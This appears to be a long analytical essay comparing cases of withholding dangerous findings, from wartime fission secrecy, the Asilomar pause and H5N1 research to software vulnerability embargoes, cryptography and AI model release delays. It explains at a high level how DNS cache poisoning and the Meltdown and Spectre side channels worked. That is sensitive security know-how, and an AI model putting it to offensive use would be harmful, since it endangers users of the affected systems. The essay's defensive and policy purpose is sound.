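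Withholding the results didn't keep others from thinking of graphite either. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet atomic project"), write that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov proposed a graphite reactor in 1940, though he was discussing the prospects of heavy water that November.

The secrecy ended in stages, and nobody had agreed in advance on what would end it. Smyth's account appeared days after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and described plutonium in some detail. The withheld papers took longer. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) draws on letters in which John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, asked colleagues in March 1946 whether he could print 18 items. The president of the American Physical Society agreed that further delay would only slow research,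 but he worried about a public scare over spies. A former head of the bomb project's declassification committee replied that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone, but that doing so would be prudent. Two papers on the discovery of plutonium, submitted in January and March 1941, appeared in April 1946.

### What the silence told outsiders

The American censorship kept results secret, but its existence was public. TIME reported that US scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

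Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that foreign articles on uranium had disappeared and inferred that other countries had begun secret work on a bomb, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science and to Stalin. The Linda Hall Library adds that he found no fission papers from Britain, America or Germany over two years.

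Flerov was right, but his letters may not have mattered much. The Soviet physicist Maslov had already urged military work on atomic energy in his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*. He based his case on research papers, most of them published abroad, so earlier openness had also helped alert Soviet scientists. In October 1941 a spy in London supplied a British government report that judged a bomb feasible. Holloway says Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the intelligence chief suspected a trap and partly because the German army was approaching. He connects Stalin's September 1942 order to start a small project with later intelligence about German work. Dyakov and Gurevich report that one of Flerov's letters reached the science official but that the fate of the originals remains unclear. A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New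 York Review of Books also doubted that a letter to Stalin alone could explain the decision.

Flerov could infer from the silence only that a project probably existed. The stolen report gave the Soviet government a reason to think that a bomb would work and an estimate of what building one would take. Similarly, if an AI company suddenly stops publishing on some subject, a specialist at a rival company may guess that the subject has become important, but still needs to find out how to do the work. The guess is easiest when the company used to publish regularly, because outsiders are more likely to notice the change.

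### Recombinant DNA: a pause with a task

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. In 1971, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later, an easier technique made such work possible in many laboratories. Scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

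Berg and ten colleagues published their answer, now known as the Berg letter, in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories also proposed an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines.

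The scientists kept no findings secret, because the basic technique was already in print. The pause therefore depended on everyone who could do the work holding off. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

About 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, with journalists and a few lawyers present, to decide which experiments could resume and under what conditions. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger, using sealed laboratories for riskier work and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. These rules replaced the general pause after seven months. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter that had called for the pause.

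No known epidemic or injury to the public followed, but that does not show that the pause prevented one. The NIH relaxed its rules over the next several years as experience accumulated, and harm still did not appear. Most of the experiments were probably safer than the scientists had feared. Even so, a seven-month delay was minor compared with the harm they thought possible, and in 1974 they did not have the later experience to draw on.

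Critics objected mainly to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, making public policy in private. The organisers had also confined the discussion largely to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings about a planned Harvard laboratory and suspended the riskier experiments in the city. A review board of local residents, none of them specialists in the field, then recommended letting the work proceed with additional safeguards. Their report weakens the claim that only experts could have handled the question, although the residents could work from the NIH guidelines.

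The scientists also had more money at stake than one might expect of academics. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors and a signatory of the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines bound institutions that took NIH grants, but not private companies. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should start such discussions early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

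### H5N1 influenza: sixty days that became a year

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people. That year, two teams made forms of it that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it repeatedly from ferret to ferret. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 gene into the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

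Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011, while the papers were still under review at *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel the journals to follow its recommendation. By then the authors, editors, reviewers, board members and some officials had seen the full manuscripts, and the conference audience knew that the experiment had worked.

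On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, to allow time for discussion. Redaction soon proved difficult in practice because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed the full data, but no system existed for deciding who could have the data or for stopping its further spread. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

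The board reversed its advice at the end of March. Its members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. They had learned that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's experiment had not died, and they gave more weight to the data's value for tracking outbreaks. One dissenting member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could send his paper to the journal. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, about six months after the call for redaction.

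The pause in experiments lasted until 23 January 2013, more than six times as long as announced. Researchers had intended it to allow time for discussion and for governments to review their safety rules, but had set no condition for ending it. When it ended, they resumed work only where governments had settled the rules, and those with US funding had to wait longer.

Nobody has traced an outbreak or an attack to the two papers, and it is hard to identify an outbreak that officials stopped because of them. The case therefore offers little evidence on whether the board was right the first time or the second. It is much better evidence that a distribution system needs to be ready before anyone proposes redaction.

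### Comparing the cases

| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the silence or pause | A few laboratories in 1939, many more later | Any laboratory with the technique | Two teams for the papers, a small field for the experiments |
| Commercial stakes | Hopes for nuclear power | Patents and the first biotechnology companies | Small, apart from grants and careers |
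| Could others detect cheating? | Publication yes, secret research no | Only if colleagues talked | Publication yes, experiments less easily |
| Task for the waiting time | None in 1939, bomb development later | Writing safety rules | Discussion and a loosely defined policy review |
| Length | About five years for the plutonium papers | 7 months, or 23 until the NIH guidelines | 6 months for the papers, 12 for the experiments |

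Having few holders helped less than one might expect. The 1939 plan needed the consent of only a few laboratories but failed because one refused, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. The 1974 pause succeeded even though it needed many more people to cooperate. Berg's group asked for less, since scientists could continue most of their work and publish what they already had. The group also didn't face anyone in Joliot's position, with a finished result and a rival close behind.

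Cheating was easy to detect when someone published a paper, but harder when they experimented in secret. In a later breach of the DNA rules, early in 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material, and the public learned of the breach only months later, from a journalist. An AI company that promised its rivals to hold back a model could likewise use it in secret, though it could not secretly sell it to the public.

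The DNA pause is also the best example of a wait with a defined task. The scientists had to prepare a meeting for a set date and produce a document. The flu researchers had a date but no condition for finishing, and they missed the date by ten months. This contrast fits the stopping rule, but it comes from only two pauses, which also differed in the danger, the decade and the number of governments involved.

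These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot establish how often withholding works. There is little record of scientists who considered withholding a result and then published it without incident. No one can test what would have happened if the carbon measurement had been published in 1940.

The comparison between these scientists and an AI company is weakest on internal use. The biologists and flu researchers stopped the dangerous work itself, whereas a company that delays a release usually keeps working with the model. The wartime fission scientists are a closer match, since they used their withheld knowledge to build something more powerful. But they worked under a government at war and had no customers or shareholders.

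Szilard and Breit could compensate physicists for delaying publication by recording the date of each manuscript to protect the author's claim to the discovery. A recorded date would not recover the sales that an AI company loses to a competitor while it waits. However, the company may have longer before a rival catches up than Szilard had in 1939, when the French published within days of the Columbia group's finding. Any well-equipped laboratory could measure neutrons from uranium, while matching a frontier model takes enormous computing power.

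## Secret flaws in software and cryptography

People who find security flaws in software must choose between silence and publication far more often than physicists or biologists do. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, had reported more than 2,000 by mid-2025. The field has therefore developed routines for making this choice, and researchers have measured how some of them work.

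### From private report to publication

The usual routine is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can repair a flaw and tells the public later. It has four steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer project that maintains the software, a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The finder sets a deadline, after which the details become public whether or not a repair exists.
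3. The vendor writes, tests and ships a patch, and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, so that other defenders can check the repair and look for similar flaws.

Until then, everyone who knows observes an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date.

Google Project Zero (2019) explains that before its researchers set deadlines, they spent over a decade letting vendors choose when to disclose flaws. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. A vendor that believes nobody else knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry. Under the team's 90-day deadline, only 95 of 2,131 flaws, or 4.5%, became public before users had a patch.

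One objection to publishing an unrepaired flaw is that it helps attackers. Google Project Zero replied that one flaw is usually only part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find flaws without help. This argument is weaker now that language models can do much of that work. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) advises vendors to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears, because AI can work out the flaw from the patch. She also reports that AI has made it more likely that several parties will find the same flaw.

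Both changes make a long embargo less useful, and those who find flaws are shortening their disclosure deadlines. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets new deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

| Finder and type of flaw | Deadline in December 2026 | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, most flaws | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
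| Anthropic, high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, flaws under active attack | 7 days | None |

Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users while vendors were still improving their repair processes. Some vendors might also fix the bugs Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones, or give up on meeting the deadline. Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about how long to wait after a patch before publishing the details. Project Zero used to give users an extra 30 days to install the patch, but has dropped this as pointless. Anthropic will still wait 30 days, down from 45, and will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

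### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as google.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 2008, a server that asked for an address accepted the first reply with the right transaction number, which was one of 65,536 possible values. An attacker could forge a reply with a guessed number. But if the guess failed, the server stored the genuine answer, sometimes for days, and the attacker had to wait before trying again.

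Early that year the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could avoid the wait by making the server look up 1.google.com, then 2.google.com and so on, getting new guesses each time. One successful forgery could redirect traffic for google.com itself. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008), Kaminsky's test attacks worked in as little as 10 seconds.

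The DNS flaw was in a design that vendors shared, so a patch from one could have shown attackers how to target the others. *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole* (Prince, 2008) reports that 16 researchers met on 31 March and agreed to coordinate a patch across all platforms. The vendors chose 8 July for the release. In the meantime, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, contacted roughly 150 vendors (Faber, 2008, *Responsible Disclosure*). The flaw stayed secret for those 14 weeks. More than 80 vendors took part in the July campaign (Claburn, 2008, *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*).

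The patch made attackers guess a second number as well, which cut their chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 163 million or less. It also hid the attack method that had made the fix urgent. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate for 30 days, and planned to explain the flaw at a conference on 6 August.

This public part of the embargo went worse. Administrators had to decide whether to install a disruptive patch without knowing what it was for, and some experts suspected a publicity stunt. Kaminsky briefed two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced both. On 21 July the German researcher Halvar Flake, who thought silence did more harm than good, posted his guess about the flaw. A detailed explanation then appeared on the website of Ptacek's employer. The firm soon removed it, but copies had already spread.

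The details were therefore public 13 days after the patch and 16 days before the planned talk. Attack code followed on 23 July, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier thought a leak was inevitable because too many people knew about the flaw. Even without a leak, skilled attackers would soon have found it. Kaminsky (2008) notes in *Black Ops 2008* that the first outsider to work out the flaw needed about two days.

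Faber also measured how quickly users installed the patch. In one group of home users, the vulnerable share fell from 70% to 47% over the first weekend. In a group of organisations' servers, it fell from 62% to 25% in a month and then levelled off. He concluded that the long private phase had added little risk, and that 30 days between releasing the patch and publishing the details would have been enough. This conclusion applies mainly to users who were going to install the patch.

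### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018

To save time, modern processors carry out some instructions before checking whether they should. If they shouldn't have, they discard the results, but traces remain in the chip's memory cache. Communications of the ACM describes how a malicious program can detect those traces by timing how fast the chip retrieves data. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks used this to read other programs' data, such as passwords.

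Jann Horn of Project Zero discovered both in April 2017 and told the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, according to the Taipei Times (2018). A normal 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August. Google extended the deadline twice, eventually to 9 January 2018, because makers of chips and operating systems had to work on the repair.

It is unclear how many people knew about the flaws before publication, but they were spread across much of the industry. Microsoft told several antivirus companies a few weeks ahead, and some Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, also learned early, but American cyber officials did not. Intel's reason, according to *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws*, was that it had no sign of anyone exploiting them. That is a weak reason, because a warning is most useful before attacks begin. In MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private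 Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*, Art Manion of CERT/CC called the response "reasonably successful" but thought it should have included more vendors and the federal government.

During the embargo, other researchers found the same flaws. A team in Graz, Austria, reported its discovery to Intel and learned that it was the fourth to do so within months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018). The cryptographer Paul Kocher contacted Intel in December and got a similar answer, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Although vulnerable chips had been on sale for about two decades, several groups found the flaws at nearly the same time, probably because they were building on the same recent research.

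The repair also gave the secret away. Programmers develop the Linux operating system in public, so anyone could watch them make large, urgent and poorly explained changes to how it handles memory. The Graz researchers wondered why companies were putting so much effort into the changes. Willison (2018) quotes another observer, who thought the work looked like a security patch "being readied under pressure from a deadline". These observers inferred a secret flaw from the sudden activity, much as Flerov had inferred a secret bomb project when papers stopped appearing.

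By early January outsiders had worked out enough about the flaws that the companies published on 3 January, six days early, according to SecurityWeek. The embargo had lasted 216 of its planned 222 days. That is a good record for secrecy, but an attacker may still have found the flaws during those seven months.

### Does disclosure speed up repairs?

Project Zero's experience suggests that deadlines work, but the team was judging its own policy. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested the effect of disclosure with data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. They used the dates when vendors learned of flaws, when the flaws became public and when patches appeared to estimate the chance that a vendor still without a patch would release one at any given moment.

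Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to finish a patch on any given day. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance each day would take 100 days on average, and one with a 2.5% chance would take 40. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that kept their code private.

The disclosed flaws were not chosen at random, so some of the difference may have other causes. Press attention, for instance, could lead to both earlier disclosure and a faster patch. The study also measured how fast vendors released patches, not how many users attackers harmed in the meantime. It supports setting a deadline, but cannot show whether 90, 60 or 30 days is best.

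### How often others find the same flaw

How long a flaw should stay secret depends partly on how soon someone else is likely to find it independently. Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw. A private group had collected these exploits between 2002 and 2016 without telling the vendors. The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws that were still secret. A flaw and its exploit remained secret for 6.9 years on average.

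Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for separate reports of the same flaw in more than 4,300 bug records from open-source projects, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered at least once within a year. For Android, about 20% were rediscovered within 90 days.

Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. People who sell or use exploits prefer flaws that others are likely to miss, whereas many researchers search popular browsers with similar tools, often for a reward. Ablon and Bogart also counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues missed such people too, since attackers do not file bug reports. Both estimates may therefore understate how often attackers find the same flaws, which is what matters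 most to defenders.

They are also old. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing as models improve, but gives no rate. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a similar argument by security expert Himanshu Anand, who no longer thinks the first person to find a flaw is probably the only one.

If others rediscover 20% of flaws in a year at a steady rate, they find about 5% during a 90-day embargo. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, which is only an assumption, they would find 42% in 90 days and 17% in 30 days. An increase of that size would make shorter deadlines easy to justify, provided that vendors could meet them.

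### Decades of secrecy in cryptography

Government cryptographers have kept some discoveries secret for much longer than people who find software flaws do. One was differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by studying how small differences between messages change the encrypted results. A team at IBM knew of it in 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which became the US standard for civilian encryption. The team made DES resistant to the attack but did not explain the reasons for its design.

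Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990 and noticed that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and Its Strength Against Attacks* (1994) that IBM had already known about the method. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, IBM kept it secret because it could break many other ciphers and the United States would lose an advantage if it were published.

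The secret lasted 16 years, but it protected only the users of DES. Designers elsewhere kept making ciphers without knowing about the attack. The Japanese cipher FEAL, published in 1987, turned out to be very weak against it. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder would have tried to warn those designers too.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, withheld an invention rather than a flaw. In 1970 its researcher James Ellis showed that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. American academics published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and these became the basis of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ did not disclose its work until 1997.

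Although GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, its real head start was thus only a few years. After 1976, its silence could hide little more than the fact that it had been first. Both secrets eventually came out, so they are not evidence of how long the best-kept secrets last.

### What carries over to a model

The software embargoes support the case for giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing when it let selected organisations use a powerful unreleased model to repair their software. The DNS measurements suggest that such a head start should last long enough for vendors to write patches and for users to install them. A quarter of the servers in one of Faber's groups were still vulnerable a month after a well-publicised release.

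Deadlines carry over less easily to AI models. Project Zero sets a deadline for another company, which has to fix the flaw before it is published. An AI developer that withholds its own model would be setting a deadline for itself, which is easy to miss. When Anthropic announced its shorter limits, it admitted that some serious flaws had passed the existing 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. A developer's deadline for its own model would probably have little force unless an outside body enforced it.

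It would also be reckless to release a dangerous model just because a date had arrived. A deadline could instead require the developer to disclose the model's existence and its test results. Project Zero takes a similar approach to software flaws in a trial announced by Willis (2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product and the deadline, but no technical details.

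The largest difference from a software flaw is that no single patch can fix the dangers a model creates. An identifiable vendor can usually fix a software flaw in a new version. A model that is good at finding flaws may threaten thousands of programs, including some that nobody maintains. If it can also help with biological weapons, much of the necessary defence lies outside software. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests reduces misuse of that model, but not of a rival's. The developer therefore needs a condition other than a patch for ending the wait, such as having scanned a certain share of critical software.

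Releasing a model can also undermine embargoes on individual flaws. If a model found a secret flaw once, a user might get it to find the flaw again.

### The joint statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now face this problem in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish them because neither affected systems in use.

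Anthropic handled later findings differently. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The NSA had already urged organisations on 2 December to change their cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued the same day with seven other companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice but did not mention the new weaknesses.

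OpenAI and Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research poses no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have not named the affected algorithms. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has explained whether the findings break those algorithms or only weaken them.

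They ask users to move to the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These standards are meant to resist future quantum computers and use different mathematics that does not have the new weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to move critical systems earlier.

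As with the DNS patch, users have to take a disruptive step without knowing exactly why. Johnson describes online fears that widely used encryption was already broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days. Some of the confusion came from separate Anthropic papers on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. One of the algorithms, ML-KEM, is among those users are now supposed to adopt. The NSA has announced no plan to abandon it, and the weaknesses do not appear serious enough to justify doing so.

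The DNS vendors could ship a patch on one day, but every organisation has to replace its cryptography itself, often in equipment that is hard to update. If the new attacks eventually allow decryption, replacement will not protect messages already intercepted and stored. The joint statement also sets no date for publishing the details, which makes it more like IBM's arrangement with the NSA than Project Zero's deadlines. Unlike in the IBM case, the public knows that a weakness exists and what to do about it.

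The secret may not last as long as IBM's did. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months, though they have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. They acknowledge in their statement that American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Both have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Keeping the secret will depend partly on those safeguards until most organisations have replaced the vulnerable methods.

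## How long companies have waited, 2019 to 2026

AI companies don't publish a log of when each model was finished and when it was released, so anyone who wants the interval has to piece it together from system cards, blog posts and testers' reports. For software flaws, Google's Project Zero records when it reported each flaw and when the patch appeared, so it can count the days between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement, but gives no average. Its own study of how long AI chips stay in use had to date models by publication.

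In the table, "undisclosed" means the developer's account of the model omits the date. A dash means the information is missing from the table, though the developer may have given it.

| Model | Counted from | First internal use | Limited release | General release | Time elapsed | Stated reason for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | Announcement, February 2019 | Undisclosed | Research partners, by August 2019 | 5 November 2019 | About 9 months | Fear of misuse |
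| First Claude | Training, spring 2022 | 2022, for safety research | – | Deployment under way by March 2023 | About 9 to 12 months | Safety research, avoiding a race |
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days | Safety research, testing and improvement |
| GPT-5 | METR's first checkpoint, 10 July 2025 | – | – | 7 August 2025 | 28 days | – |
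| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 42 days to limited release | Ability to exploit software flaws |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | – | By September 2026 | – | US government involvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | News of the delay, 7 August 2026 | Undisclosed, "weeks before launch" | 3 September 2026 | Planned for days later | 27 days to limited release | Stronger cyber safeguards |
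| Claude Fable 5.1 | Knowledge cutoff, June 2026 | – | – | About 1 September 2026 | At most about 3 months | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | November 2026 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | – | – | – | By December 2026 | – | – |

The elapsed times start from different events, so they don't rank the companies by caution. For Mythos Preview, the starting date is Anthropic's date for the first internal use of an early version, and the publication date of 7 April comes from hugobowne's *Overview*, an online guide to the system card. For Astra, the earliest firm date is that of Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was still developing the model then, so the 27 days don't measure how long a finished Astra waited.

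### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given, in February 2019. It had trained four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The company worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email and fill social media with abuse. It released only the smallest in February, then a 355-million-parameter version in May and a 774-million one in August. The largest came out on 5 November, the date of ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

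OpenAI planned to study each version in use before deciding on the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that four research institutions studied the larger models before the public had them. Some did so under a contract that OpenAI later published in summary. The contract barred partners from passing the model on and required an update every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

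Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the versions. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million one 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. The increase between the first two was bigger, so by this measure the August release of the 774-million model was the riskier decision.

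Other results were less reassuring. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised the largest model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. The estimate was so high because people write most posts. If machines wrote 1% of posts and the detector misjudged 5% of both human and machine posts, about five in six of the posts it flagged would be by people.

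OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing spam and phishing, but none who had written code for it. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the early discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. So publicising a danger can attract some potential misusers, though in this case they lacked the skill to do much. Forum monitoring couldn't reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

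By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released their own 1.5-billion-parameter model while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI did not know before the announcement how soon other labs would catch up, and could seldom find out afterwards how far they had got.

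By November 2019, other developers had released larger models than GPT-2, so the last few months of waiting did little to protect the public. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field one complete example of a staged release. The earlier months were more useful, because the detection research and credibility studies done then informed the decision about the 774-million-parameter version.

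The lack of visible misuse could mean that the delay prevented harm, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation is more likely, because the Brown model was freely available for part of the delay and OpenAI still found no misuse. OpenAI could not have known this in February.

Staged release also fails if the model's weights leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a service on its own computers, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

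### The first Claude, held back in 2022

Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it or publicize the decision to withhold it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, explains that the company prioritized using the model for safety research. By then, the company had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

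This condition for release did not depend on Claude itself. A model that is no better than what people can already use gives rivals little new reason to hurry, so the harm Anthropic feared from releasing Claude shrank as others advanced. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did much to satisfy the condition. But such a rule lets the least cautious company set the date for everyone. Under it, Anthropic would have had no reason to stop waiting if nobody else had released a strong chatbot.

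Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account on a podcast in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he recalled fearing a launch would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei has an interest in his company's reputation for restraint, but the 2023 explanation makes it unlikely that he invented the motive afterwards.

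Anthropic may have given up a lot by waiting and gained little. A public race began within about nine months of Claude's training, when another company launched a chatbot. Those months could still have been valuable if Anthropic used them for research it could not have done while serving customers, but it has not published enough about that work for anyone to judge. It also gave no exact date for the end of training or the start of deployment, so the table gives only a range.

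### GPT-4: a safety delay or ordinary finishing work?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of GPT-4's training to August 2022. The company launched the model on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later. The upper end is more likely because OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its launch since early August.

People often cite those months as a precedent for delaying a finished model on safety grounds, and OpenAI's description supports this. It began recruiting outside experts in August and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from cybersecurity to nuclear risk. It wrote that it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before launch. One reason for the wait was acceleration risk, its term for the danger that a launch would provoke a race in which companies lowered their safety standards.

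Exam scores also suggest that the model's knowledge was in place early. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the main post-training method of the time. The average score on multiple-choice questions from a range of exams rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, with scores falling on some exams, including calculus, and rising on others, including chemistry. By this measure, OpenAI's staff had a model of roughly GPT-4's final ability about seven months before the public did.

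However, a model that scores well on exams can still be hard to use. The experts OpenAI hired to look for dangers found the raw model hard to work with, so they mostly tested versions with some post-training. In one post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. A second model is trained to predict their rankings, and the first is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make GPT-4 more helpful, more accurate and more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

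The results also combined safety gains with commercial ones. According to the system card, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. People also preferred its answers to those of an earlier GPT-3.5 on 70% of prompts, an ordinary commercial improvement. According to the launch announcement, as quoted by Willison, six months of "iteratively aligning" the model improved its factuality and ease of steering as well as its refusals. A company unconcerned with catastrophic risk would still have wanted most of this work.

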